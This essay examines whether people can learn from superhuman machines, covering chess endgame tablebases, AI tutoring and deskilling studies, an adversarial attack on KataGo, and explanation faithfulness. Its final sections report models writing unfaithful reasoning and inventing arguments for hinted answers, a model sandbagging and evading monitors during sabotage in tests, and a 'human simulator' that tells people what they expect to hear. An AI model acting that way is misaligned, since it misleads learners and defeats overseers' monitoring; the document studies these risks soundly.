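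Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built an early tablebase at Bell Laboratories for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls how Thompson explained the method to him:

1. The program generates every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all.
2. It marks a position 0 if the defender is in checkmate.
3. It marks a position 1 if the attacker can reach a 0 in one move.
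4. It marks a position 2 if every move the defender can make leads to a marked position.
5. It keeps working backwards in this way until it can mark no more positions.

The highest number was 61 half-moves, so the side with the queen needs at most 31 moves to win. To play perfectly, the attacker always moves to the available position with the lowest number, and the defender to the one with the highest. By 2018 programmers had solved every ending with up to seven pieces.

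### Grandmasters against a perfect defence

Chess players used to think queen against rook was an easy win. In the late 1970s Thompson challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, to prove it against Thompson's chess machine Belle, which defended using the tablebase. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) analyses the two games Browne and Belle played and dates them to 1977, though other accounts give 1978.

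Browne started from one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from a win, and had 50 moves and two hours to finish. He gave up the first game after 45 moves. Twelve of his moves were inaccurate, and together they added 23 moves to the shortest possible win. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from almost the same position. He again made twelve inaccurate moves, but they added only 19 moves, and he won on the last move allowed.

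Jansen doubts that Browne learned much in the week between the two games. The games were similar until about move 31, and Jansen thinks Browne may have been a little lucky to reach the pattern that won the second one. *Browne v Belle*, a chess.com blog post by DavidMMIX, describes this pattern as a repeating zugzwang that filled the last 16 moves. In zugzwang, a player has to move but would be better off not moving. Other people can learn the pattern, as an International Master in Jansen's experiments later won a game with it.

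Friedel once persuaded the world champions Karpov and Kasparov to try the ending together against a computer, and they failed. He also says that Peter Leko, then 14, failed one evening, worked out a strategy in bed that night, and played flawlessly against the computer the next morning. Friedel does not give the starting position, so Leko's task may have been easier than Browne's, but the story suggests that a strong player can find a workable method alone.

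To see why experts had thought the ending easy, Jansen used the tablebase to check 24 games between masters. The players with the queen wasted an average of 0.72 moves per turn, so each turn brought them only 0.28 moves closer to a win. At that rate, they could beat a perfect defender within 50 moves only if they started at most 14 moves from a win. But their opponents made even worse mistakes, and the players with the queen won all 24 games.

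### Which endings gave up rules

The chess endgame of king and pawn against king has yielded useful rules, though not a complete set. *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (Haworth and Velliste, 1998) reports that in 75.7 percent of White's winning positions with Black to move, White only has to keep pushing the pawn. Many of the other wins depend on the opposition, where the kings face each other and the player who has to move must give way.

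Exceptions remain. With White's king on d1, White's pawn on c3 and Black's king on f8, White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2. Programmers who tried to cover the whole ending kept adding rules and finding positions the rules didn't handle.

People have found patterns in the queen against rook endgame, but no full method for winning it. Besides Browne's zugzwang, they have the "third-rank defence", which Rubery, in *Mark Rubery Chess*, attributes to the grandmaster John Nunn. The rook guards the third row from the edge so that the attacking king cannot cross it. A player who knows this pattern can at least recognise what is delaying the win.

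Between 1992 and 1995, Nunn published three books that used Thompson's databases to analyse more than twenty endings. Haworth and Velliste consider the books a prime example of how people can turn raw data into theory that players can use at the board. Nunn was confident that endings would continue to be explained "in more human friendly terms".

*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that John Roycroft, whom it calls the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the chess ending of two bishops against a knight and then took a test on it. He mastered at least part of the ending, but not all of it.

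Michie and Hayes-Michie then studied two bishops against a queen, an endgame with about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters, but some may have been too busy to reply. The exercise produced no rules, but this does not show that none exist.

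### Knowledge with no short description

The rules of chess and Thompson's procedure describe the queen-and-rook tablebase in a few pages. Anyone who follows them will reproduce all 1.9 million entries, but a mainframe took half a day to do it. A description can help a person only if it is both short and quick to use, which is also the idea behind the cognitive window.

Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to make the same difficult classification in chess:

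| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching ahead | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Looking up the answer in a table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Decision tree learned by a machine | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The decision tree took about an eighth of the time of searching and used about a twenty-seventh of the memory of the table. The classification must therefore have contained regularities that the learning program could exploit. But a person would struggle to memorise a tree that fills 2,500 words of computer memory, and its questions might make no sense to a chess player.

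Some parts of a chess ending seem to have few regularities. Jansen fixed the other three pieces and wrote on each square how many moves the win would take with the queen there. A few patterns were clear, such as much faster wins when the queen gave check, but most of the other numbers looked random. He could see no way to explain many of them without setting out a large part of the tree of possible continuations.

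A rule with exceptions can still be worth learning if mistakes rarely change the result. Nearly every position with queen against rook is a win, so an inaccurate move usually only delays it. A player who starts 31 moves from a win and has 50 moves to achieve it can waste 19, so a rule is accurate enough if it wastes no more than 0.38 moves per move played, on average. In the pawn ending, one wrong king move can turn a win into a draw, so the exceptions matter more.

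A neural network is a more promising source of lessons than a tablebase. AlphaZero's network evaluates positions that were not in its training, and it could not do this well without having found regularities. But if Steiner is right that much of the success of networks comes from many weak connections, a person might learn the strongest regularities without playing much better.

### Knowledge that lies in the search

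A player who cannot find a rule can try to calculate instead. In Jansen's 24 master games, masters made rapid progress when the win was less than about seven moves away, probably because they could calculate all the way to the end. They also made some progress when it was more than about 15 moves away, where there were more good moves to choose from and simple rules helped, such as keeping one's own king away from the edge.

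Between those distances, masters lost about one move for every move they made, so they would have made no progress against a perfect defence. The win was too far off to calculate, the rules of thumb worked badly and the books contained no suitable examples. Browne made most of his mistakes when he was 14 to 20 moves from a win. Jansen suggests that Browne got stuck further from the end than the average master did because he calculated better.

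Jansen also had people, from amateurs to an International Master, play against programs with access to the tablebase. The people won only two of their 36 games, although many ended early. ChipTest, a chess program that looked nine half-moves ahead, won six of its seven games. Its main advantage seems to have been its ability to search, which a person could not have learned from a short lesson.

People can replace calculation with a pattern when the same situation keeps coming back. Once Browne had reached his repeating zugzwang, he could keep using the same idea without calculating all 16 moves. If each winning line is different, the player has to calculate each one, and the machine's moves in one game will not help much in the next.

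### When the machine's categories are not ours

People may have no concept for a regularity that a machine has found. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton that learned which chess positions are illegal. In one session, the user gave it two illegal positions with the kings next to each other, on c4 and d5 in one and c5 and d6 in the other. CIGOL grouped the pairs of row numbers, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, into a new relation, which it labelled p39. It then prompted the user for a better name, and the user typed "adjacent".

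The user could name the relation because people already have the idea of adjacency. CIGOL could have used a relation that paired 4 with 5 but also 2 with 7 just as well, but the user would probably have had no name for it.

Lomasov and colleagues looked for such a mismatch in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They chose six human concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight deep in the opponent's territory, protected by pawns). They trained probes on four of the network's 18 layers to detect whether a position showed a given concept. In the early layers, the probes were right up to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, their accuracy typically fell to between 50 and 65 percent, not much better than guessing.

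The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so memorised openings are useless. Experts selected 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions for all six concepts. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best kind of probe fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6.

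Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network depends on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers represent chess in an alien way. Less dramatic explanations are also possible. The deeper layers have to choose a move, so they may discard information that is no longer useful for that. They may also store a concept in a form that these probes cannot detect. The probes may also have learned quirks of the ordinary positions, which would make them less accurate on Chess960 regardless of what the network represents.

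The drift is not universal. In McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, probe accuracy typically levelled off in the deeper layers instead of falling. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied is not superhuman and plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so its unfamiliar categories may be worse than human ones. If they are, people would gain nothing by learning them.

### Missing groundwork and strong habits

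Sometimes the knowledge is teachable but the learner is not ready for it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilisers work but can run only one trial. If the farmer knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, a trial that combines them gives information about both. A farmer who has never heard of nitrogen has no reason to think that the two fertilisers' effects are related.

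Let ρ be the correlation between the two effects, and suppose that chance adds as much variation to the trial as each effect has. The best single trial then removes this share of the farmer's uncertainty, measured as average variance:

(1 + ρ)² / (2(2 + ρ))

If ρ is 0.9, a farmer who knows this can remove 62 percent of the uncertainty, while one who treats the effects as unrelated can expect to remove only 25 percent. Davies and Sankar prove that such knowledge is more useful when a few concepts explain most of what the learner wants to know, and that it has no value when data is unlimited. In an experiment in Uganda that they describe, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data. This experiment is close to Michie's comparison, except that the concepts did not come from a machine.

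A chess player who does not know about the opposition sees many king-and-pawn positions as separate facts. The order of lessons matters too. Haworth and Velliste suggest starting with positions close to the goal and working outwards. A learner who can already win every position within seven half-moves of promoting the pawn only has to learn how to get from nine half-moves to seven. Each lesson then stays within the learner's zone of proximal development.

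A learner's habits can also get in the way, as they may have for the grandmaster who did not learn to value space over material. In queen against rook endgames, people like to give check, but Jansen found that checking is better than a random move in only about 58 percent of positions. He wrote a defending program based on the assumption that opponents favour checks and attacks, and it chose moves likely to lead them into mistakes. Five players, one of them the chess computer ChipTest, wasted an average of 1.36 moves per turn against it, compared with 0.99 against a perfect defence.

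Habit is probably not the whole explanation, because ChipTest's losses also rose, from 0.67 to 0.90. The program may have found positions that were harder for everyone. It also had to make inferior moves to reach them, and on average it lost slightly more from these moves than it gained.

### How much a teacher can save

A simple problem shows how much difference good teaching can make. Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 are labeled "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.01.

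If the examples are random, the learner has to wait until some fall close to the threshold. With n examples, the nearest one on each side is on average about 1/n away, so the learner needs on the order of 100 examples.

A learner who can choose the questions does much better. Asking about 0.5 shows which half contains the threshold, asking about the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and so on. After k questions, the remaining interval has length 1/2ᵏ. Seven questions are enough, because 1/2⁷ is about 0.008.

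A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples. If the threshold is 0.37, the teacher can say that 0.365 is a "no" and 0.375 is a "yes". For an accuracy of 0.0001, the learner would need about 10,000 random examples or 14 questions, but the teacher would still need only two.

The two examples are enough only if the learner knows that there is a single threshold. Someone who thought the "yes" group might be a band in the middle would learn where the band began but not where it ended, so the teacher would have to add that 1 is also a "yes". Someone who memorised the two examples without generalising would learn nothing about other numbers, such as 0.6.

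To choose good examples, the teacher also has to know what the learner can perceive and how they generalize. Suppose the rule is that lines longer than 0.37 count as a "yes". Examples at 0.365 and 0.375 would mark the threshold closely, but they may look identical to a person judging by eye. It might be better to show 0.17 as a "no" and 0.57 as a "yes", since a learner who splits the difference will arrive at 0.37. A learner who doesn't could put the threshold anywhere between the two examples and be wrong by up to 0.2.

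Schut and colleagues' trials on earlier versions of AlphaZero gave them little evidence of how a grandmaster would generalise from four puzzles.

Good teaching also cannot make up for a lack of regularity. If the "yes" and "no" answers followed no pattern, even a perfect teacher would have to list them all.

### Not yet taught well, or not teachable?

One failed lesson cannot show that something is unteachable, whereas one person who learns it shows that it is teachable. To find out which is more likely, researchers could use an ending such as queen against rook, where the tablebase can score every move:

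1. **Search for short rules.** A program looks for the best rule of each length, and the researchers measure how many moves it loses per move. If even the longest rules that a person could learn lose too much, there is probably nothing short to teach in those terms.
2. **Test people with the best rule in view.** If they play well with the rule but badly without it, they need more practice or a more memorable lesson. If they play badly even with it in view, the rule is too hard to apply.
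3. **Give them unlimited time and let them move the pieces.** If this makes up the difference, what they lacked was search.
4. **Teach a comparable group an ending that people are known to be able to learn.** The teachers and hours should be the same. If this group fails too, the teaching is probably at fault.
5. **Try several kinds of lesson and keep testing on new positions.** If scores are still rising, the teaching is not finished. If different methods all stop at the same level while the comparison group succeeds, these learners have probably reached their limit.

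The researchers should report the results by each position's distance from the win. An average could hide the benefit of a lesson that helped only with positions 7 to 15 moves from the win, where masters get stuck.

Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but there is some evidence about queen against rook. The International Master in Jansen's experiments studied the ending between sessions. Across his games against a perfect defence, he lost about one move for every move he played, both before and after studying, so the study did not help him make progress. But Jansen checked two endgame books against the tablebase and found that their analysis of the deeper positions was seriously flawed. If the master relied on books like these, he had never been properly taught the part of the ending he most needed to learn.

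## Does getting answers from a machine stop people from learning its methods?

Even when a skill is teachable, people may never learn it if a machine will do the work for them. School mathematics is a good subject for testing this because pupils can certainly learn it. If they fail to, the way they used the machine is a likely cause.

### Pupils with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which teachers helped design and which gave hints instead of answers.

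KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. When all three groups then took a test without a chatbot, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower.

Pupils did much better in the practice sessions with either chatbot, but those results were a poor guide to how much they learned. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". Adding hints prevented most of the harm but produced no measurable learning gain, even though pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems with them. Perhaps the hints showed pupils which method to use, which is often the hardest part to work out.

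However, people can learn from text written by a language model. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who received no help. The gains from human tutors' hints did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's.

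### Reasons without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) varied what the machine told people and when. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions: one before the machine gave any help, one with its help and one afterwards without it.

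The help came from a simulated AI system that was always right. In one experiment, people saw its recommendation and explanation before they answered. In another, they answered first, then saw both and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation. For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without AI and were told only whether they were right.

The scores below show how much of the possible improvement people made. Someone who goes from 50 to 75 percent correct has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

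| AI help | People | Score with AI help | Later score without help | Later score after right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation by itself taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did. Gajos and Mamykina got the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants. A person who reads that avocados are high in fat still has to use that fact by noticing which meal contains avocado, but can skip that step if the recommended answer is also shown.

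The idea came from research on navigation aids, which compared two map displays. Both showed people where they were, and one also had arrows marking when to turn. People found their way equally well with either display, but learned more without the arrows.

People learned surprisingly little when they answered first. In all three experiments, Gajos and Mamykina also had people answer some questions without AI, then told them whether they were right and why. People learned well from these questions, with scores of 0.32 to 0.35, although they got much the same information. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to a verdict on their answer than to optional advice. People may also have accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation without thinking about the explanation.

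No single experiment compared all three kinds of AI help, so the comparison between them is indirect. People also took the test within minutes of the lesson. Explanations alone helped people who said they enjoy effortful thinking more than others; they scored 0.39 on the later questions, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

### Explanations that show where the limit lies

The kind of explanation may matter too. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's sex, weight, units of alcohol drunk, time spent drinking and whether their stomach was full. Participants made 40 predictions with feedback after each, then 40 without feedback.

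The feedback differed between three groups:

- **Counterfactual** (41 people): a change that would have reversed the result, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit.
- **Causal** (43 people): "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units."
- **Control** (43 people): "John is over the limit."

The counterfactual group predicted correctly 63.6 percent of the time, the causal group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, at about four more correct answers out of 80. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports these figures as test scores, but they are averages over both halves of the study.

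The counterfactual group's advantage did not differ significantly between the two halves, and Warren and colleagues conclude that the explanations caused no learning from the first half to the second. But people saw each explanation only after they had answered, so an advantage in the first half must have come from earlier explanations, unless the groups differed from the start. A test before the lesson would have shown whether they did.

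A counterfactual also gives the learner a second case on the other side of the limit, much as a good teacher gives one example just below a limit and one just above it. To test whether the explanation adds anything beyond this second case, researchers could show the control group the same case as an ordinary example.

People rated counterfactual explanations as more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Learners' ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between explanations.

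### Doctors on the days without AI

Experts could also lose a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date.

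The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

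Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which using AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the loss of skill is real, the trials may overstate the gain, because in any trial where the same doctors work with and without AI, using it may already have lowered their unaided score.

Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspects overreliance was partly to blame. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software throughout. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible causes, including trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

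*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The percentages measure how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
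|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved significantly with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the start, so using the software neither taught them to find more growths on their own nor made them worse at it.

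Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a loss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a decline.

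### Which games do chess players ask about?

Most people decide for themselves when to consult a machine, unlike the pupils and doctors, who did not choose which kind of AI help they received. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,251 people on Lichess, a free chess site where players can ask the program Stockfish to analyse a finished game. The analysis shows how much each move gained or lost and which move would have been best. The study covers up to 50 games per person, all against computer opponents, because in those games the person who asked for the analysis was almost certainly the human player.

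Players were more likely to request an analysis after a win (21 percent) than after a loss (11 percent), though losses seem to have been the better games to analyse. Each analysed loss was associated with a gain of about 0.05 points in later accuracy, on a scale where the average was 88 out of 100, and each analysed win with a drop of the same size. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses.

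Keen players request more analyses, but they also improve more than others even without them. To separate the effect of motivation from that of the analyses, Riedl and Bogert used differences in access, such as whether a player had yet discovered the analysis feature. After this correction, the analyses had no average effect on later play. But keen players may also discover the feature sooner, so the correction may not have removed all of the effect of motivation. The study also could not measure how carefully people read an analysis, so it is good evidence that requesting an analysis is not enough, but weaker evidence that careful study would not help. Motivation is a less likely explanation for the improvement of Go professionals, since they had no obvious reason to become keener in 2017.

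Stronger players gained more per analysed game than weaker players, at least before the correction, so free access to the same program may widen the gap between them. Access may also make their play more alike. Riedl and Bogert sorted 42 updates to the site by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis", a rough way to identify updates that involved the analysis feature. In the 15 days after those updates, the variety of openings fell by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas after other updates it rose by 0.19.

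Professional Go players, by contrast, began to break with precedent earlier in the game after 2016. The two findings are compatible, because a whole profession can drop its old openings and take up the same new ones.

### What the learner still has to do

Attempting a problem before seeing the machine's answer seems to help people learn only if the answer doesn't then replace their own thinking. People learned little when they could revise their answers after seeing the machine's recommendation, and more when their answers were final or when they had to work out the answer from an explanation.

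People also learned more when they were given explanations. Burgermaster, Gajos and colleagues, in *The role of explanations in casual observational learning*, had already found that right-or-wrong feedback alone did not improve people's knowledge of nutrition, while feedback with explanations did. The colonoscopy software marks a growth without showing which features identified it, and Stockfish shows the best move without explaining it. Neither produced a clear lasting gain. Explanations aren't always enough, though. Some explanations in the Island Game made people play worse, and pupils with GPT Base could have asked for explanations at any time.

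The evidence that practising without the machine helps is less direct, because none of these studies varied how much of it people did. The pupils who practised without a chatbot did better on the test than those who practised with GPT Base. But the Polish doctors regularly worked without AI, and their detection rate still fell. A doctor who misses a growth usually gets no sign of it at the time, so working unaided may not maintain a skill unless people also find out what they missed.

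### Skills that nobody has yet

In nearly all these studies, people were learning things that others already knew. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a useful lesson because the reader already knows what avocados and fat are. A concept from M − H, the machine's knowledge that people lack, may not be expressible in terms the reader already knows.

Because a program can find counterfactuals without using words, they may work better for such concepts. In the 9.Bg5 chess puzzle, for example, a learner could compare the positions with Black's pawn on h6 and on h7. The grandmasters did not practise on matched pairs like this, but they did attempt each puzzle before seeing the solution, so they met one condition for learning.

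Gajos and Mamykina warn that their results may not apply to experts making important decisions, who might think harder about the machine's advice. A grandmaster may therefore learn more from a recommendation than someone taking a short online quiz does. But if the Polish result is right, experienced people can also come to rely on a machine, since the doctors in that study had been practising for an average of 27.6 years.

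Relying on machines could prevent people from acquiring skills that nobody has yet. If trainees let a machine find every growth or every best move, fewer of them may become expert enough to learn anything from M − H. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after using the software, which is somewhat reassuring. But each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and a doctor who trains with the software from the first day might develop differently.

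## How can a learner tell whether the machine's lesson is true?

A pupil who cannot do a task is badly placed to judge a teacher who can. When the teacher is a superhuman system, even the best experts are in this position. How they can check a lesson depends on the subject:

- In a game, they can try the lesson out and see who wins.
- In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step.
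- In science, they can turn the lesson into a prediction and test it on new data.
- In other subjects they may have only the teacher's word. Nobody can quickly check a machine's forecast of what a law will do over thirty years.

A single lesson can mix these kinds. A chess player can test a machine's move by playing it, but the result does not show whether the machine's explanation of the move was right.

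### A blind spot in a superhuman player

A program that beats everyone is strong overall but can still misjudge particular positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a weakness in KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which found a more serious flaw.

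The new adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with enough search to play well above the best human level. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

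Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and he won even when he gave the bot a nine-stone head start. With that head start, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

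This is one of the clearest cases of knowledge passing from a machine to a person. Pelrine played new games unaided, some against programs that the adversary had not trained on. He had no comparison group, but many players had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. The lesson was short and easy to check, since every game ended in a win or a loss. But it concerns a weakness in certain programs and does not help anyone play better Go against people.

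Because of this flaw, KataGo can rate an outcome as almost certain and be wrong, which can mislead people who study with it. Leela Zero, which Choi and colleagues used to score moves, has the same flaw. Both studies of professional play concentrated on the opening, when such large rings have hardly had time to form, so the flaw probably did not distort their main results.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

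In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games began from positions with these rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47 percent of its games against a repaired network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including a later stage of the developer's own repair. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program and let the program search deeply before every move.

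| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs helped somewhat, since adversaries won less often and generally needed more training. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round repair in 81 percent of games when the program searched little, but in 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. Another adversary found a new flaw in a KataGo network from the end of 2023. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, then couldn't capture a stone in return because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

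People find the different versions of the ring attack much alike and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs never learned to recognise the ring in general, although human amateurs learn to do so easily. A program may therefore still get similar cases wrong after a developer fixes a known mistake, so students have reason to be careful.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

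A machine can also give a correct answer with a wrong explanation. Suppose a chess program moves its queen to prevent a capture six moves later, and a language model explains the move by saying that queens belong in the centre. A student who copies the move will do well in that game, but will then keep putting queens in the centre, where they may be in danger. The explanation is unfaithful because it does not describe what produced the move.

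An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if people can test it separately, as mathematicians did with the clue that led to the knot theorem. Faithfulness matters most when they can't, because the machine's success is then the only reason to believe its explanation. That success supports the explanation only if the explanation describes how the machine succeeded.

Researchers have studied faithfulness mainly in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments showing that a slanted prompt can distort an earlier model's written reasoning without the reasoning mentioning the slant. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested newer models by adding hints about the answer to test questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para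 as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often invented arguments for those answers.

Leaving out a hint is less serious than inventing an argument, and may not always make an explanation unfaithful. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated as faithful by other measures. In *Lie to Me*, the share of models' reasoning rated as faithful also depended on the scoring method, at 69.7 percent with one method and 82.6 percent with another.

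A learner often sees only the final answer, which may reveal less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a count in which models acknowledged a hint in 87.5 percent of their chains of thought, compared with 28.6 percent of their answers. The count relied on keywords, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. When the chain of thought is available, it is worth reading along with the polished explanation.

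### Written reasoning may become less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage.

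These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The statement shows that a chain of thought is now weaker evidence of how the model reached an answer, but it doesn't show that Astra misleads people who ask it to teach them.

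Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they do write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model.

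Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs its activations through the same layers several times so it can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### A teacher that repeats what people believe

Even a readable explanation could come from a model that has learned to say what its listener wants to hear. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a model that predicts what security cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look fine whatever was happening. The model must represent the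 tampering to predict the footage, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

The obvious method is to train the model by asking it questions and rewarding the answers that people judge correct. Two quite different models would do well under this training. A "direct translator" reports what the model itself represents, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the available evidence and gives that as its answer.

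Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about the weather and check its answers against a wind gauge. While the gauge works, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. Then the gauge jams at zero during a storm. The direct translator infers from the other instruments that it is windy. The human simulator answers that there is no wind, because people who trust the gauge would believe that.

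Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no method of training by feedback can guarantee an honest model if the feedback depends only on the model's behavior. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, because an honest model and a dishonest one can behave identically on every question people can check. Honest models are still possible, and may even be likely. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine what happens inside a model.

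This problem is severe in teaching because a learner who wants something from M − H, the machine's knowledge that people lack, is asking about cases where people's judgement is missing or wrong. A human simulator would teach what people already know well, but fill the gap with whatever sounds right to them. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, it might recommend 9.Be3 and praise the bishop's central square, because a grandmaster would find that convincing. Chess players could eventually discover the mistake by playing, but learners in a subject without such a test might never find out.

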